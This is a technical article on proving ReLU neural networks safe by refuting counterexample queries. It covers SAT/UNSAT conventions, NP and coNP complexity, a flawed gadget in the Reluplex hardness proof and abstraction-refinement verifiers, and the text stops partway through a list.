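# Proving a neural network safe by showing that no counterexample exists

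## What it means to prove that a network is safe

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tried. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022), for example, applies it to networks for airborne collision avoidance and to classifiers of handwritten digits. The property to be proved states that every input in the region gives an output in a stated set. A counterexample is an input in the region whose actual output falls outside that set. A verifier is a program that takes the network and the property and either finds a counterexample or shows that there is none.

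In this field, a "safe" network is one that has a property somebody wrote down, and the proof guarantees only that property. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) remarks that it is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need a network. People can define narrower properties, such as that slightly altering a picture does not change its label, or that a loan decision does not depend on gender.

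### A network as a set of constraints

Each hidden neuron in the networks discussed here computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies ReLU, the function max(0, z). Training has fixed the weights and constants, so a verifier treats them as known numbers. ReLU has two linear pieces, or phases. It is active when its output equals its input and inactive when its output is zero.

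A network with one input x, two hidden neurons a and b, and one output y is enough to show most of what follows:

- a = ReLU(x)
- b = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- y = a − 2b

The input x ranges from −1 to 1. Below 0, both neurons are inactive and y = 0. Between 0 and 0.5, only a is active, so y = x. Above 0.5, both are active and y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. The output therefore peaks at 0.5 when x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

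A solver receives this network as a list of constraints and not as a program to run. With u and v for the values that enter the two ReLUs, the list is:

- u = x and v = x − 0.5
- (u ≤ 0 and a = 0) or (u > 0 and a = u)
- (v ≤ 0 and b = 0) or (v > 0 and b = v)
- y = a − 2b

Bollig proves that this translation is exact for ReLU networks of any depth, meaning that a set of numbers satisfies the constraints if and only if the network maps those inputs to those outputs. Under the constraints, the value of x determines every other variable, so searching for a suitable x is equivalent to searching for suitable values of all the variables together.

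The word "or" makes the problem hard. Without it, the list would be a system of linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming solves efficiently. Even the constraints within a single phase are linear only because the weights are constants. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) considers faults in the memory that holds the weights, where the weights become unknowns too. The constraints then contain products of two unknowns, so they are no longer linear.

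### From a property to a query

Let P(x) mean that x lies in the region, let N(x) be the network's output on x, and let Q(y) mean that the output y is acceptable. The property is that for all x, if P(x) then Q(N(x)). This is equivalent to saying that a search for an x that satisfies P(x) but not Q(N(x)) would find none.

1. The property fails exactly when "if P(x) then Q(N(x))" is false for at least one x.
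2. A statement "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false.
3. So the property fails exactly when some x satisfies "P(x) and not Q(N(x))".
4. So the property holds exactly when no x satisfies "P(x) and not Q(N(x))".

Only Q is negated. The region and the network's constraints stay the same, because a counterexample must be an input from the region, paired with the output the network computes for it. The network, the region and the negated property form the query. A verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) if the query has a solution and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if it has none.

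SAT therefore means that the network is unsafe. Readers often reverse this because "satisfied" sounds like good news about the property, but the solution satisfies a description of bad behavior. The rules of the field's annual competition use the same convention. A specification file defines counterexamples, and a tool proves the property by showing that the file is unsatisfiable (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Notation adds to the confusion because many papers, including the one by Cohen and colleagues, use Q for the negated output condition, which describes the unwanted outputs.

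The principle of proving a statement by refuting its negation is much older than neural networks. In *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory* (1960), Davis and Putnam used it in a method for proving theorems of first-order logic by machine. They called a formula valid if it is true under every interpretation, and based their method on the "obvious fact" that "R is valid if and only if ~R is inconsistent", where ~R is the negation of R. Their contribution was a practical way to carry out the refutation. In *A History of Satisfiability* (2009), Franco, Martin and Zhang give a version that fits networks more closely, in which an argument is valid exactly when its premises are inconsistent with the negation of its conclusion. Here the premises are the network's constraints and the input region, and the conclusion is that the output is acceptable.

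For the small network, take the property "y ≤ 0.6". Its exact negation is y > 0.6. Solvers built on linear programming usually work with the slightly wider condition y ≥ 0.6, which does no harm to a proof, since if no input reaches 0.6 then none exceeds it. The output peaks at 0.5, so the query is UNSAT and the property holds. The property "y ≤ 0.4" goes the other way. At x = 0.5 the neurons give a = 0.5 and b = 0, so y = 0.5, and that one input refutes the property. (The wider condition does cause trouble when a property holds with nothing to spare. For "y ≤ 0.5" the query y ≥ 0.5 has the solution x = 0.5, which is not a counterexample.)

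VNN-LIB, the competition's standard format for queries, cannot express "for all", so people must negate their properties by hand. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists this among the format's weaknesses. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version with a precise mathematical meaning, but its queries are still existential, so a query is SAT when some input makes every assertion in the file true. If an engineer forgets to negate the property and writes y ≤ 0.6 in the file, the answer is SAT, perhaps with x = 0, a harmless input. That mistake is easy to spot, but a mistake in the input region is worse. If the file requires both x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1, no input qualifies, so the query is UNSAT whatever the network does, and the property holds only because it covers no inputs. Removing the output condition and checking that the rest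 of the query is SAT catches this error.

### Why tests do not settle it

Suppose someone runs the small network on 21 evenly spaced inputs: −1, −0.9, −0.8 and so on up to 1. The largest output is 0.5. This settles "y ≤ 0.4", which fails, but leaves "y ≤ 0.6" open, because a different network could give the same 21 results and still break the property. One such network adds three neurons to the output:

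50·ReLU(x − 0.24) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.25) + 50·ReLU(x − 0.26)

This extra term is zero everywhere except between 0.24 and 0.26, where it forms a spike of height 0.5. None of the 21 inputs falls in that interval, but at x = 0.25 the altered network outputs 0.75. A finer grid would catch this spike, but any finite set of test points leaves gaps, and a narrower spike can fit inside one.

Tests can contribute to a proof if something else accounts for the untested inputs. The slope of the original network never exceeds 1 in either direction, and every input in the region lies within 0.05 of a test point. Its output is therefore no more than 0.05 above a tested output, which limits it to 0.55 and proves "y ≤ 0.6". But the bound on the slope must also hold for every input in the region, and no number of tests can establish that.

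### Robustness becomes a disjunction

Negating a property changes its logical structure. The most common example is local robustness. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. It is locally robust around a given picture if the correct class keeps the highest score for every picture within a small distance of the original. If the classes are cat, dog and fox and the picture shows a cat, the cat score must exceed both the dog score and the fox score for every picture within that distance.

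A counterexample is a nearby picture on which at least one of the two conditions fails, meaning that the dog score or the fox score is at least the cat score. Ladner and colleagues describe this disjunction over all the other classes as the encoding the competition requires for robustness.

An input that satisfies "A or B" exists exactly when some input satisfies A or some input satisfies B. A verifier can therefore check each rival class in a separate query with a single inequality on the output. For ten digits, that makes nine queries. If all nine are UNSAT, the classifier is robust in that region, and a single SAT result shows that it is not. A property that itself contains an "or", such as "the top class is cat or dog", cannot be split this way, because it may hold everywhere even though neither "always cat" nor "always dog" does. Its negation is "the top class is not cat and not dog",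 and one query must check both conditions on the same input.

Instead of using separate queries, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) encodes the whole property in one extra output that is positive exactly when the property holds, so a single procedure can handle several "or" clauses. ReLU neurons can compute this output because max(s, t) = ReLU(s − t) + t. Applying this identity repeatedly gives the highest score among the rival classes, and subtracting that from the correct class's score gives the new output. Cohen and colleagues rely on a similar reduction when they assume that every network has one output y and every query has the form y > c. The small network already has that form.

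### Properties that do not fit in one query

Some properties compare two runs of the same network. Monotonicity, for example, requires that raising the input never lowers the output. A single query can still check this by including two copies of the network's constraints. For the small network, a counterexample is a pair of inputs x and x′ in the region with x ≤ x′ and N(x) > N(x′). The inputs 0.5 and 1 give outputs 0.5 and 0, so the network is not monotone. Wurm shows that monotonicity and a form of fairness (changing a protected attribute must not change the decision) both need only a single "for all", which one query can handle. The older VNN-LIB format allowed only one network per file, so people merged the copies into one model beforehand. In the new version, as Roy and colleagues explain, a file can declare that two networks are the same, and a solver can reuse the bounds it derived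 for one copy on the other.

The method fails when a property has the form "for every x there is a z such that ...". Bollig gives the example of a network that can produce every output, meaning that for every y there is an x with N(x) = y. For the small network, this is true of every y in the interval from 0 to 0.5. The negation is "there is a y in that interval that no x produces", which still contains a "for all" because "no x produces y" is a claim about every x. Running the network once therefore cannot confirm that 0.3, for example, is a missing output. That would take a proof that no x produces 0.3, and the interval contains infinitely many other values of y.

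Two of Wurm's examples come from security. One is the claim that a classifier is robust nowhere, meaning that every input has a small change that alters its class. Attack experiments that succeed on every sampled input support this claim only for the sample. The other is a backdoor, a small patch of pixels that forces a chosen class on every picture that carries it. Here the quantifiers come in the opposite order, because a single patch must work for every picture. If each pixel can take only finitely many values, one query per patch would determine whether a backdoor exists, but nine pixels with 256 gray levels each allow about 4.7 × 10²¹ patches. Wurm proves that detecting such backdoors does not reduce to a polynomial number of robustness queries, unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false.

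Not every "there is" causes this problem. If it refers only to the network's output on a given input, it adds no real choice, since the input determines the output. A claim that says only "there is an input such that ..." is already a query, so it doesn't need to be negated, and an answer of SAT proves it. The compiler in *Vehicle* (2022), a tool for writing network specifications, negates a property that has only "for all", passes on unchanged a property that has only "there is", and reports an error if the two are mixed.

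### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier may also answer "unknown". It is sound if it never answers UNSAT when a counterexample exists, and complete if it always answers SAT or UNSAT given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. So is a program that runs the network on random inputs, answers SAT if one of them breaks the property, and otherwise answers "unknown".

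Completeness is possible for ReLU networks because n hidden neurons have at most 2ⁿ combinations of phases, and within each combination the query is a linear system. Working through all the combinations can still take impossibly long. Davis and Putnam's procedure for first-order logic has no guarantee of finishing, and it runs forever on a formula that is not valid. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is both sound and complete for ReLU networks. Its developers say that the computed bounds always contain the true outputs and that, on ReLU networks, the tool reaches a true or false answer given enough time (description reproduced in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

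Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. Many solvers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but a computer runs it with rounded numbers, and Roy and colleagues warn that a proof about the real-valued function may not hold for the network as it runs. In VNN-LIB 2.0, anyone writing a query must explicitly permit real-valued reasoning. In the small network, "y ≤ 0.6" holds with a margin of 0.1, far larger than any rounding error there, but "y ≤ 0.5" holds with no margin. Allowing a small numerical tolerance does not help, because it changes the query. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the UNSAT query y > 0.5 becomes y > 0.4999, which x = 0.5 satisfies.

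A single counterexample disproves the property, so many verifiers look for one before they attempt a proof. The tool NNV, from Vanderbilt University, runs the network on a fixed number of samples and analyzes the whole region only if none of them breaks the property. A SAT answer comes with an input that anyone can check by running it through the network, but an UNSAT answer alone can't be checked this way. When two tools disagree, the competition's judges therefore look for a
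counterexample from the tool that reported SAT.

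## Why proving absence can cost more than finding an example, 1971 to 2021

Running the network once is enough to check a SAT answer, but nobody knows an equally quick check that works for every UNSAT answer. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size, studied the same imbalance in logic decades before anyone verified neural networks. Their results apply to networks because ReLUs can encode logical formulas.

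### Short certificates

A certificate is data that lets a separate program check an answer without repeating the search. Complexity theorists call a certificate short if its length is at most a fixed power of the problem's length, such as the square or the cube. The check must also run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, and coNP contains those in which every "no" has one. The class P lies inside both, because a program can decide every problem in P in polynomial time without a certificate.

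Deciding whether a query has a solution is in NP, because a counterexample certifies a "yes" answer. The same counterexample certifies that the network lacks the property, so deciding whether the property holds is in coNP. For the small network and the property "y ≤ 0.4", the certificate is the number 0.5. The property "y ≤ 0.6" holds, so its proof must account for every input from −1 to 1. That proof is short because the network is tiny, but it is not known whether every safe network, however large, has a short certificate of some kind.

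### Tautologies

Propositional logic builds formulas from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values makes it true, and it is a tautology if every assignment does. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, just as a network's property holds exactly when the property's negation is unsatisfiable. One assignment that makes a formula false certifies that the formula is not a tautology. The obvious certificate that a formula is a tautology is a table of all the assignments, which has 2ᵏ rows for k variables.

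Cook (1971) proved in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* that a fast method for recognizing tautologies would give a fast method for every problem in NP. He took a machine that tests possible certificates and described its run as a formula. Its variables record, for each step, the symbol in each memory cell, the machine's state, and which cell the machine is reading. The formula requires the run to start with the given problem, each step to follow from the one before, and the machine to accept at the end. It is therefore satisfiable exactly when some certificate passes the test, so its negation is a tautology exactly when none does.

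Textbooks now usually state the theorem in terms of satisfiability, which they call NP-complete. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. CoNP-complete problems are defined the same way for coNP, and the standard example is recognizing tautologies.

Cook regarded the theorem as strong evidence that tautologies are hard to recognize, but had no proof. He also considered Davis and Putnam's procedure and reported finding no series of formulas on which it must take more than polynomial time. Later work on the length of proofs produced such a series.

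### How long a proof has to be

Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, asked whether every tautology has a short proof. They defined a proof system very broadly, as any polynomial-time procedure that turns strings of symbols into tautologies and produces every tautology from at least one string. Each string counts as a proof of the tautology it produces. Truth tables fit this definition, as do the axioms and rules in logic textbooks.

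Cook and Reckhow showed that NP equals coNP if and only if some proof system has short proofs of all tautologies. If such a system exists, its proofs are certificates, so the tautologies belong to NP. Every other problem in coNP then belongs to NP too, because it translates into a question about tautologies. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, every tautology has a short certificate, and those certificates make up a proof system. They conjectured that no conventional proof system has short proofs of all tautologies.

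Their result concerns only whether a short proof exists, and finding it could still take very long. If NP and coNP differ, then the answer to the better-known question of whether P equals NP is no. A program that decides a problem in polynomial time can also decide the opposite problem by swapping "yes" and "no", so if P equaled NP, NP would also equal coNP.

Krajíček, in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, credits the same paper with introducing the formulas that became the prime example of a tautology with no short proof in weaker systems. They express the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a hole of their own if there are only n holes. In the negated form that a solver would refute, there is one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, which is true if that pigeon sits in that hole, and there are two kinds of clauses:

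- each pigeon sits in hole 1 or hole 2 or ... or hole n
- for each hole and each pair of pigeons, at least one of the two is not in that hole

With three pigeons and two holes, the formula has six variables and nine clauses. With eleven pigeons and ten holes, it has 110 variables and 561 clauses, which is still small. Removing one pigeon makes the formula satisfiable, and the certificate fits on one line: pigeon 1 goes in hole 1, pigeon 2 in hole 2, and so on.

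Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p". A refutation is complete when it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Davis and Putnam's procedure uses this rule to eliminate variables. In 1985 Haken proved that resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formulas must grow exponentially with n. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), an online overview of the field, lists this bound and similar ones for several other proof systems.

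Counting, however, gives a short proof of the same principle. If true is 1 and false is 0, the rule for each hole becomes "the variables for this hole add up to at most 1". Adding these inequalities over all n holes limits the total to n. Each of the n + 1 pigeons contributes at least 1, so the total is also at least n + 1, which is a contradiction. Haken's theorem therefore applies only to resolution and to solvers whose reasoning amounts to resolution. On its own, it implies little about a verifier that reasons with linear inequalities. Proving that NP and coNP differ would require ruling out short proofs in every possible system.

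By early December 2026, nobody had proved that NP and coNP differ. Go Check Yourself's overview, dated 5 December, lists the question as open. Nobody has even shown that Frege systems, the ordinary axioms and rules of textbook logic, ever need proofs longer than polynomial length. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also settle that problem.

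A related question was settled in November 2026. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof from Anthropic that the algebraic counterparts of P and NP are different. These counterparts concern how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof that P ≠ NP, but *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as feeling that one "is not far".

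### Three claims about UNSAT

People who call UNSAT harder than SAT may mean that its certificates are longer, that the search takes longer, or that it is harder to decide. These three claims are not equally well supported.

For propositional formulas, the claim that some UNSAT answers have no short certificates is equivalent to the claim that NP and coNP differ, which is widely believed but unproved. The claim about certificates concerns their length, regardless of how much time a solver takes to find them.

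The claim about the search is that a solver can stop at the first solution, whereas a refutation has to cover every case. The small network has four combinations of phases:

| Neuron a | Neuron b | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | y = 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 < x ≤ 0.5 | y = x |
| active | active | 0.5 < x ≤ 1 | y = 1 − x |
| inactive | active | none | none |

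Suppose a solver works down the table. For the query y > 0.4, it finds x = 0.5 in the second row and stops. For the query y ≥ 0.6, it has to exclude all four rows, including the last, which no input can reach because x would have to be at most 0 and greater than 0.5. But if the only solution is in the last case the solver tries, a SAT answer takes as long as a refutation. A solver can also rule out cases without checking each one. Since a is at most 1 and b is at least 0, y = a − 2b can't exceed 1, which refutes the query y ≥ 1.1 for all four rows together.

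As for deciding, the claim that UNSAT is harder is false for a complete solver in the worst case. Suppose a program is certain to find a solution within T steps whenever one exists, and that T can be calculated from the size of the query. Then anyone can run it for T steps and answer UNSAT if it has found nothing. A guaranteed time limit for one answer is therefore a guaranteed time limit for the other. Cook's original notion of reduction reflects this symmetry. It lets a program consult an imaginary oracle that decides tautologies, and the program may use a "no" as freely as a "yes", so a problem and its opposite always have the same degree of difficulty. (The time limit in this argument is usually far too long to be of practical use. It shows only that the two worst cases coincide.)

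The three claims don't determine which of two individual queries is harder. The query y ≥ 1.1 is UNSAT, and proving it is trivial. A SAT query can have solutions that are hard to find, for example if they lie in a narrow spike like the one the 21 test points missed. With many inputs, the solutions can take up a much smaller share of the input space than that. If the only counterexample is one setting of 100 on-off inputs, it is one of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings.

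### The difficulty enters with the phases

With every phase fixed, the query is a linear system, which linear programming decides in polynomial time. If the system has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees a short certificate, consisting of multipliers that make the constraints add up to a contradiction. In the second row of the table, the constraints include x ≤ 0.5 and y = x, and the query adds y ≥ 0.6. Adding these three with multipliers of 1 gives 0.6 ≤ 0.5.

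Finding such a contradiction for every row proves that the small network never reaches 0.6. The same method works for any ReLU network, but with n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ rows. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance that have 300 ReLUs each. For one of these networks, a list of up to 2³⁰⁰ contradictions, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, would be a valid certificate but could be too long to write down.

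The number 2ⁿ is an upper limit, and the number of combinations that inputs can actually reach can be far lower. If n ReLUs in a single layer all receive the same single input, each switches phase at one point at most. Those points divide the line into at most n + 1 intervals, so inputs can reach at most n + 1 combinations, and a verifier can check them one by one. This is why the small network reaches only three of its four combinations. Large counts require more inputs or more layers.

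The phases also matter for certificates of SAT. Katz and colleagues argued that the query problem is in NP because a solver can present the input itself, which anyone can check by running the network on it. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found a gap in this argument. Inputs are real numbers, and the argument does not limit how many digits a solution needs. If some queries had only solutions with exponentially many digits, running the network on those solutions would not be a quick check.

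Sälzer and Lange therefore use a different certificate, one bit per ReLU that records its phase. Given those bits, the checker solves one linear program to find out whether a suitable input exists. They also show that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. With ten ReLUs, for example, there are at most 1,024 linear programs to solve, however many inputs the network has. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies the missing limit on the number of digits, so the input can also serve as a certificate. It also extends membership in NP from ReLU to every activation function made of linear pieces.

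### One clause as a network

The gap in the argument about digits affects only the claim that the problem is in NP. To show that the problem is also NP-hard, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into queries about networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation.

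Take the clause "p or not q or r", and let the network's inputs p, q and r be 1 for true and 0 for false. The value of "not q" is then 1 − q, which needs no ReLU. The clause becomes one output:

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + (1 − q) + r))

The sum in the inner brackets is the number of true literals.

| True literals | Input to the ReLU | Output of the ReLU | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
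| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Of the eight assignments, only p = 0, q = 1, r = 0 makes the clause false, and only that assignment gives c = 0. The ReLU makes one, two and three true literals all count the same. Without it, a clause with three true literals would add 3 to a total and could offset two false clauses.

For a formula with m clauses, the network adds the m clause outputs, and the query requires their total, y, to equal m. Each clause contributes at most 1, so y reaches m only if every clause is true. The network uses one ReLU per clause and grows in proportion to the formula, so the translation takes polynomial time. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the query is SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

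### A gadget that excluded nothing

An input region is defined by linear inequalities, though, and these cannot allow 0 and 1 while excluding the numbers in between. Allowing fractions would make the translation incorrect. If every input is 0.5, every literal is also 0.5, negated or not, so the three literals in each clause add up to 1.5 and each c is 1. This input would appear to satisfy every 3-SAT formula, including the unsatisfiable ones.

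Katz and colleagues saw that they had to exclude fractions. In the appendix to *Reluplex*, they limit each input x to the range from 0 to 1 and add a small piece of network, a "gadget", that computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small number ε. The query requires the result to lie between 0 and ε, which they say holds only if x is within ε of 0 or of 1. It actually holds everywhere in the range. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both ReLUs receive −0.4, so the result is 0, which the query allows. The result is largest at x = 0 and x = 1, where it equals ε, and it is 0 all the way from ε to 1 − ε. Sälzer and Lange give x = 2ε as their example and note that for every ε up to 0.5 the gadget excludes no input between 0 and 1.

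The error can turn an unsatisfiable formula into a satisfiable query. One example is the formula over p, q and r that contains all eight possible clauses, from "p or q or r" to "not p or not q or not r". It is unsatisfiable because each of the eight assignments makes exactly one clause false. But with the gadget as printed, the input p = q = r = 0.5 passes every test and gives y = 8, so the query is SAT.

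A correct gadget requires

ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.5

The left side is the distance between x and 0.5, which equals 0.5 only when x is 0 or 1. The condition therefore restricts x to those two values, even if the query puts no other limit on the input. Sälzer and Lange make the same repair, except that they move a constant to the other side. With this repair, the eight-clause formula gives y = 7 at each of the eight remaining inputs, so the query y = 8 is correctly UNSAT.

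Sälzer and Lange doubted the proof but wrote that they saw no reason to doubt the theorem itself. Katz and colleagues corrected the gadget in a different way in an extended version of their paper in 2021. According to Sälzer and Lange, that version still did not limit the digits of an input.

### One hidden layer is enough

The networks in this translation have several layers and many constrained outputs. Sälzer and Lange showed that neither is necessary. For a formula with k variables and m clauses, they build a network with a single hidden layer and a single output:

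y = (sum over the variables of ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5)) − (sum over the clauses of ReLU(1 − s))

Here s is the sum of the three literals in a clause, and each input ranges from 0 to 1. Each variable adds at most 0.5 to the first sum, and adds exactly 0.5 only if it is 0 or 1, so the first sum is at most k/2. The second sum is never negative, and when every input is 0 or 1, it equals the number of false clauses. So y can reach k/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

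For the eight-clause formula, this network has 3 inputs and 14 ReLUs. The output y can reach 1.5 only if all three inputs are 0 or 1, but at each of those eight points one clause is false and y is 0.5. Therefore y < 1.5 holds on the whole cube of inputs. In general, y < k/2 holds on the whole cube exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A verifier that could always prove or refute a single upper bound on a single output could decide whether any 3-SAT formula is satisfiable.

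This is consistent with the single-input case being easy, because here the number of inputs grows with the formula. A hidden layer with one input can only divide a line into intervals, but one with k inputs must handle all 2ᵏ corners of a cube.

Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard even if each ReLU receives only one input. In that version the clauses need no ReLUs, because the query can require each clause's sum of literals to be at least 1, a linear condition on a separate output. ReLUs remain only in the gadgets that force each input to 0 or 1, so the choice between those two values for each variable is enough to make the problem hard. The problem also stays NP-hard if the weights are limited to any three values, provided that one is zero, one is positive and one is negative. The original networks contained hidden neurons with no activation function, but the 2022 version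 proves hardness for networks that have only ReLUs.

### What coNP-completeness predicts

For ReLU networks with linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, deciding whether a query has a solution is NP-complete. A network is safe when no solution exists, so deciding safety is coNP-complete. If P and NP differ, any sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time on these networks is incomplete and must sometimes answer "unknown". If NP and coNP also differ, no certificate format can provide a short certificate for every safe network.

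Finding a counterexample is also NP-hard, so a long search may miss one that exists. The theorem therefore does not justify relying on failed attacks to show that a network is safe.

The complexity result is much less informative about any particular network. Complexity classes describe how the work grows across an infinite family of problems, and the hard families here consist of networks that somebody translated by hand from logical formulas, like those in the verification competition's SAT ReLU benchmark. Training might rarely or never produce anything similar. Sälzer and Lange, however, doubt that anyone will find a practically relevant class of networks for which the problem is easy, and they point out that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions in their theorems. Those theorems show that limiting networks to a single layer and ordinary weights doesn't rule out hard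 cases. But a class can contain very hard members even if most of the members used in practice are easy.

The difficulty of a proof depends on the number of unstable ReLUs, meaning those whose phase the known bounds do not fix, so network size is not a reliable guide. On the region from 0.6 to 1, both neurons of the small network are active for every input, so the query is a single linear system. A large network can behave the same way on a small region. If only ten of a network's 100,000 ReLUs are unstable, at most 1,024 linear systems remain to be checked.

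Solvers for logic problems have long done better than the worst case suggests. Fortnow notes that SAT solvers can work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. In 2017, Katz and colleagues compared their method for verifying neural networks to these solvers. They expected it to perform poorly in the worst case, but found that it could ignore many of the ReLUs during a search. They reported that earlier specialized tools had handled only very small networks, such as one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, while theirs proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons.

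## Checking simplified networks and discarding false counterexamples, 2010 to 2022

Pulina and Tacchella presented one of those early specialized tools, NEVER, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). NEVER gave its solver a simplified version of the network and tested any counterexample on the original. Later methods used the same approach on larger networks but simplified them in different ways.

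### Boxes around a curve

Pulina and Tacchella used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), in their networks instead of ReLU. This S-shaped curve rises from 0 to 1 and has no linear pieces, so a solver for linear constraints cannot handle it directly. They therefore covered it with boxes of width p and height p/4, each with its lower left corner on the curve. The curve stays inside the boxes because its slope is never more than 1/4. For each input, the constraints allow any output within the box, including the true output and many false ones. A smaller p reduces the range of false outputs.

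The tool works in rounds:

1. The solver, HySAT, searches for inputs for which the boxes allow an output outside the permitted range.
2. If there are none, the property holds and NEVER stops.
3. Otherwise, HySAT returns a small range for each input, and NEVER runs the real network on the midpoints of those ranges.
4. If the real output breaks the property, the network is unsafe. If it does not, NEVER divides p by 1.1 and starts again.

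An input that breaks the property only in the simplified network is a spurious candidate, or in most papers a "spurious counterexample".

Pulina and Tacchella trained a network to predict the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. All the positions in the training data lay within 0.35 meters of the center, and they wanted to prove that the network's predictions would always stay within that limit too. NEVER found real counterexamples for limits of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 meters, but proved a limit of 0.575 in 11 rounds and about 6 seconds. A limit of 0.6 took one round and less than a second, because even the coarsest boxes stayed within it. In another experiment, NEVER added each spurious candidate to the training data and retrained the network, then proved a limit of 0.45 for the retrained network.

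The network had only three hidden neurons. The figure of 20 neurons that Katz and colleagues gave for earlier tools comes from the follow-up study *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (2012). A later survey by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, whose authors include both Pulina and Tacchella, concludes that the encoding hardly scales to deep networks. One reason is the cost of precision. For a limit of 0.65 meters, which the coarsest boxes already prove, smaller boxes made the same check far slower:

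| p | Variables | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

The rounds may also continue forever, because the boxes always include outputs slightly beyond the true ones, no matter how small p becomes. NEVER therefore cannot prove a property that holds with no margin.

### Which answers carry over

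The NEVER tool can rely on an UNSAT answer because the boxes only add behaviors. The boxes are a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that keeps every true solution and may add false ones. If the relaxed query has no solution, neither does the original. A solution to the relaxed query may be false, so the verifier has to run the real network on it.

In the small network from the first section, suppose the constraint b = ReLU(x − 0.5) is weakened to b ≥ 0. The earlier refutation of y ≥ 1.1 used no fact about b except b ≥ 0, so it also holds for the relaxation, and the UNSAT answer carries over to the real network. For the query y ≥ 0.6, the solver might return x = 0.8 with a = 0.8 and b = 0, which gives y = 0.8. The real network outputs 0.2 at x = 0.8, so this candidate is spurious and the query remains open.

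A simplification that removes behaviors can make the solver miss real counterexamples, but any counterexample it still finds is real. For example, if the solver considers only the cases in which neuron a is inactive, then y is always 0 and the query y > 0.4 is UNSAT, even though the real network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5. Testing is also a simplification of this kind, since it keeps only the tested inputs.

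| The simplification | UNSAT answer | SAT answer |
|---|---|---|
| only adds behaviors | carries over | needs checking |
| only removes behaviors | does not carry over | carries over |
| does both | does not carry over | needs checking |

Ordinary methods for compressing a network usually produce a smaller network whose output is slightly higher than the original's on some inputs and slightly lower on others. *DeepAbstract* (2020) groups neurons that behave similarly on some inputs and replaces each group with a single neuron. The smaller network stays accurate, but transferring a proof about it to the original requires a separate argument.

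### Merging neurons so that the output can only rise

Linear constraints with "or" describe ReLU networks exactly, so these networks do not need boxes. They are difficult to verify because of their number of neurons. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz reduce that number by merging neurons in the same layer. They assume a query of the form y > c and ensure that the merged network's output is never below the original's. If the merged network never exceeds c, neither does the original.

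Merging arbitrary neurons would break this guarantee. For example, merging a and b in the small network into one neuron, ReLU(x), and adding their outgoing weights, 1 and −2, would change the output to −ReLU(x), which is never positive. The query y > 0.4 would then be UNSAT, again the wrong answer.

Elboher and colleagues therefore merge two neurons only if they agree in two respects:

- whether their outgoing weights are all positive or all negative
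- whether raising the neuron's value raises or lowers the network's output

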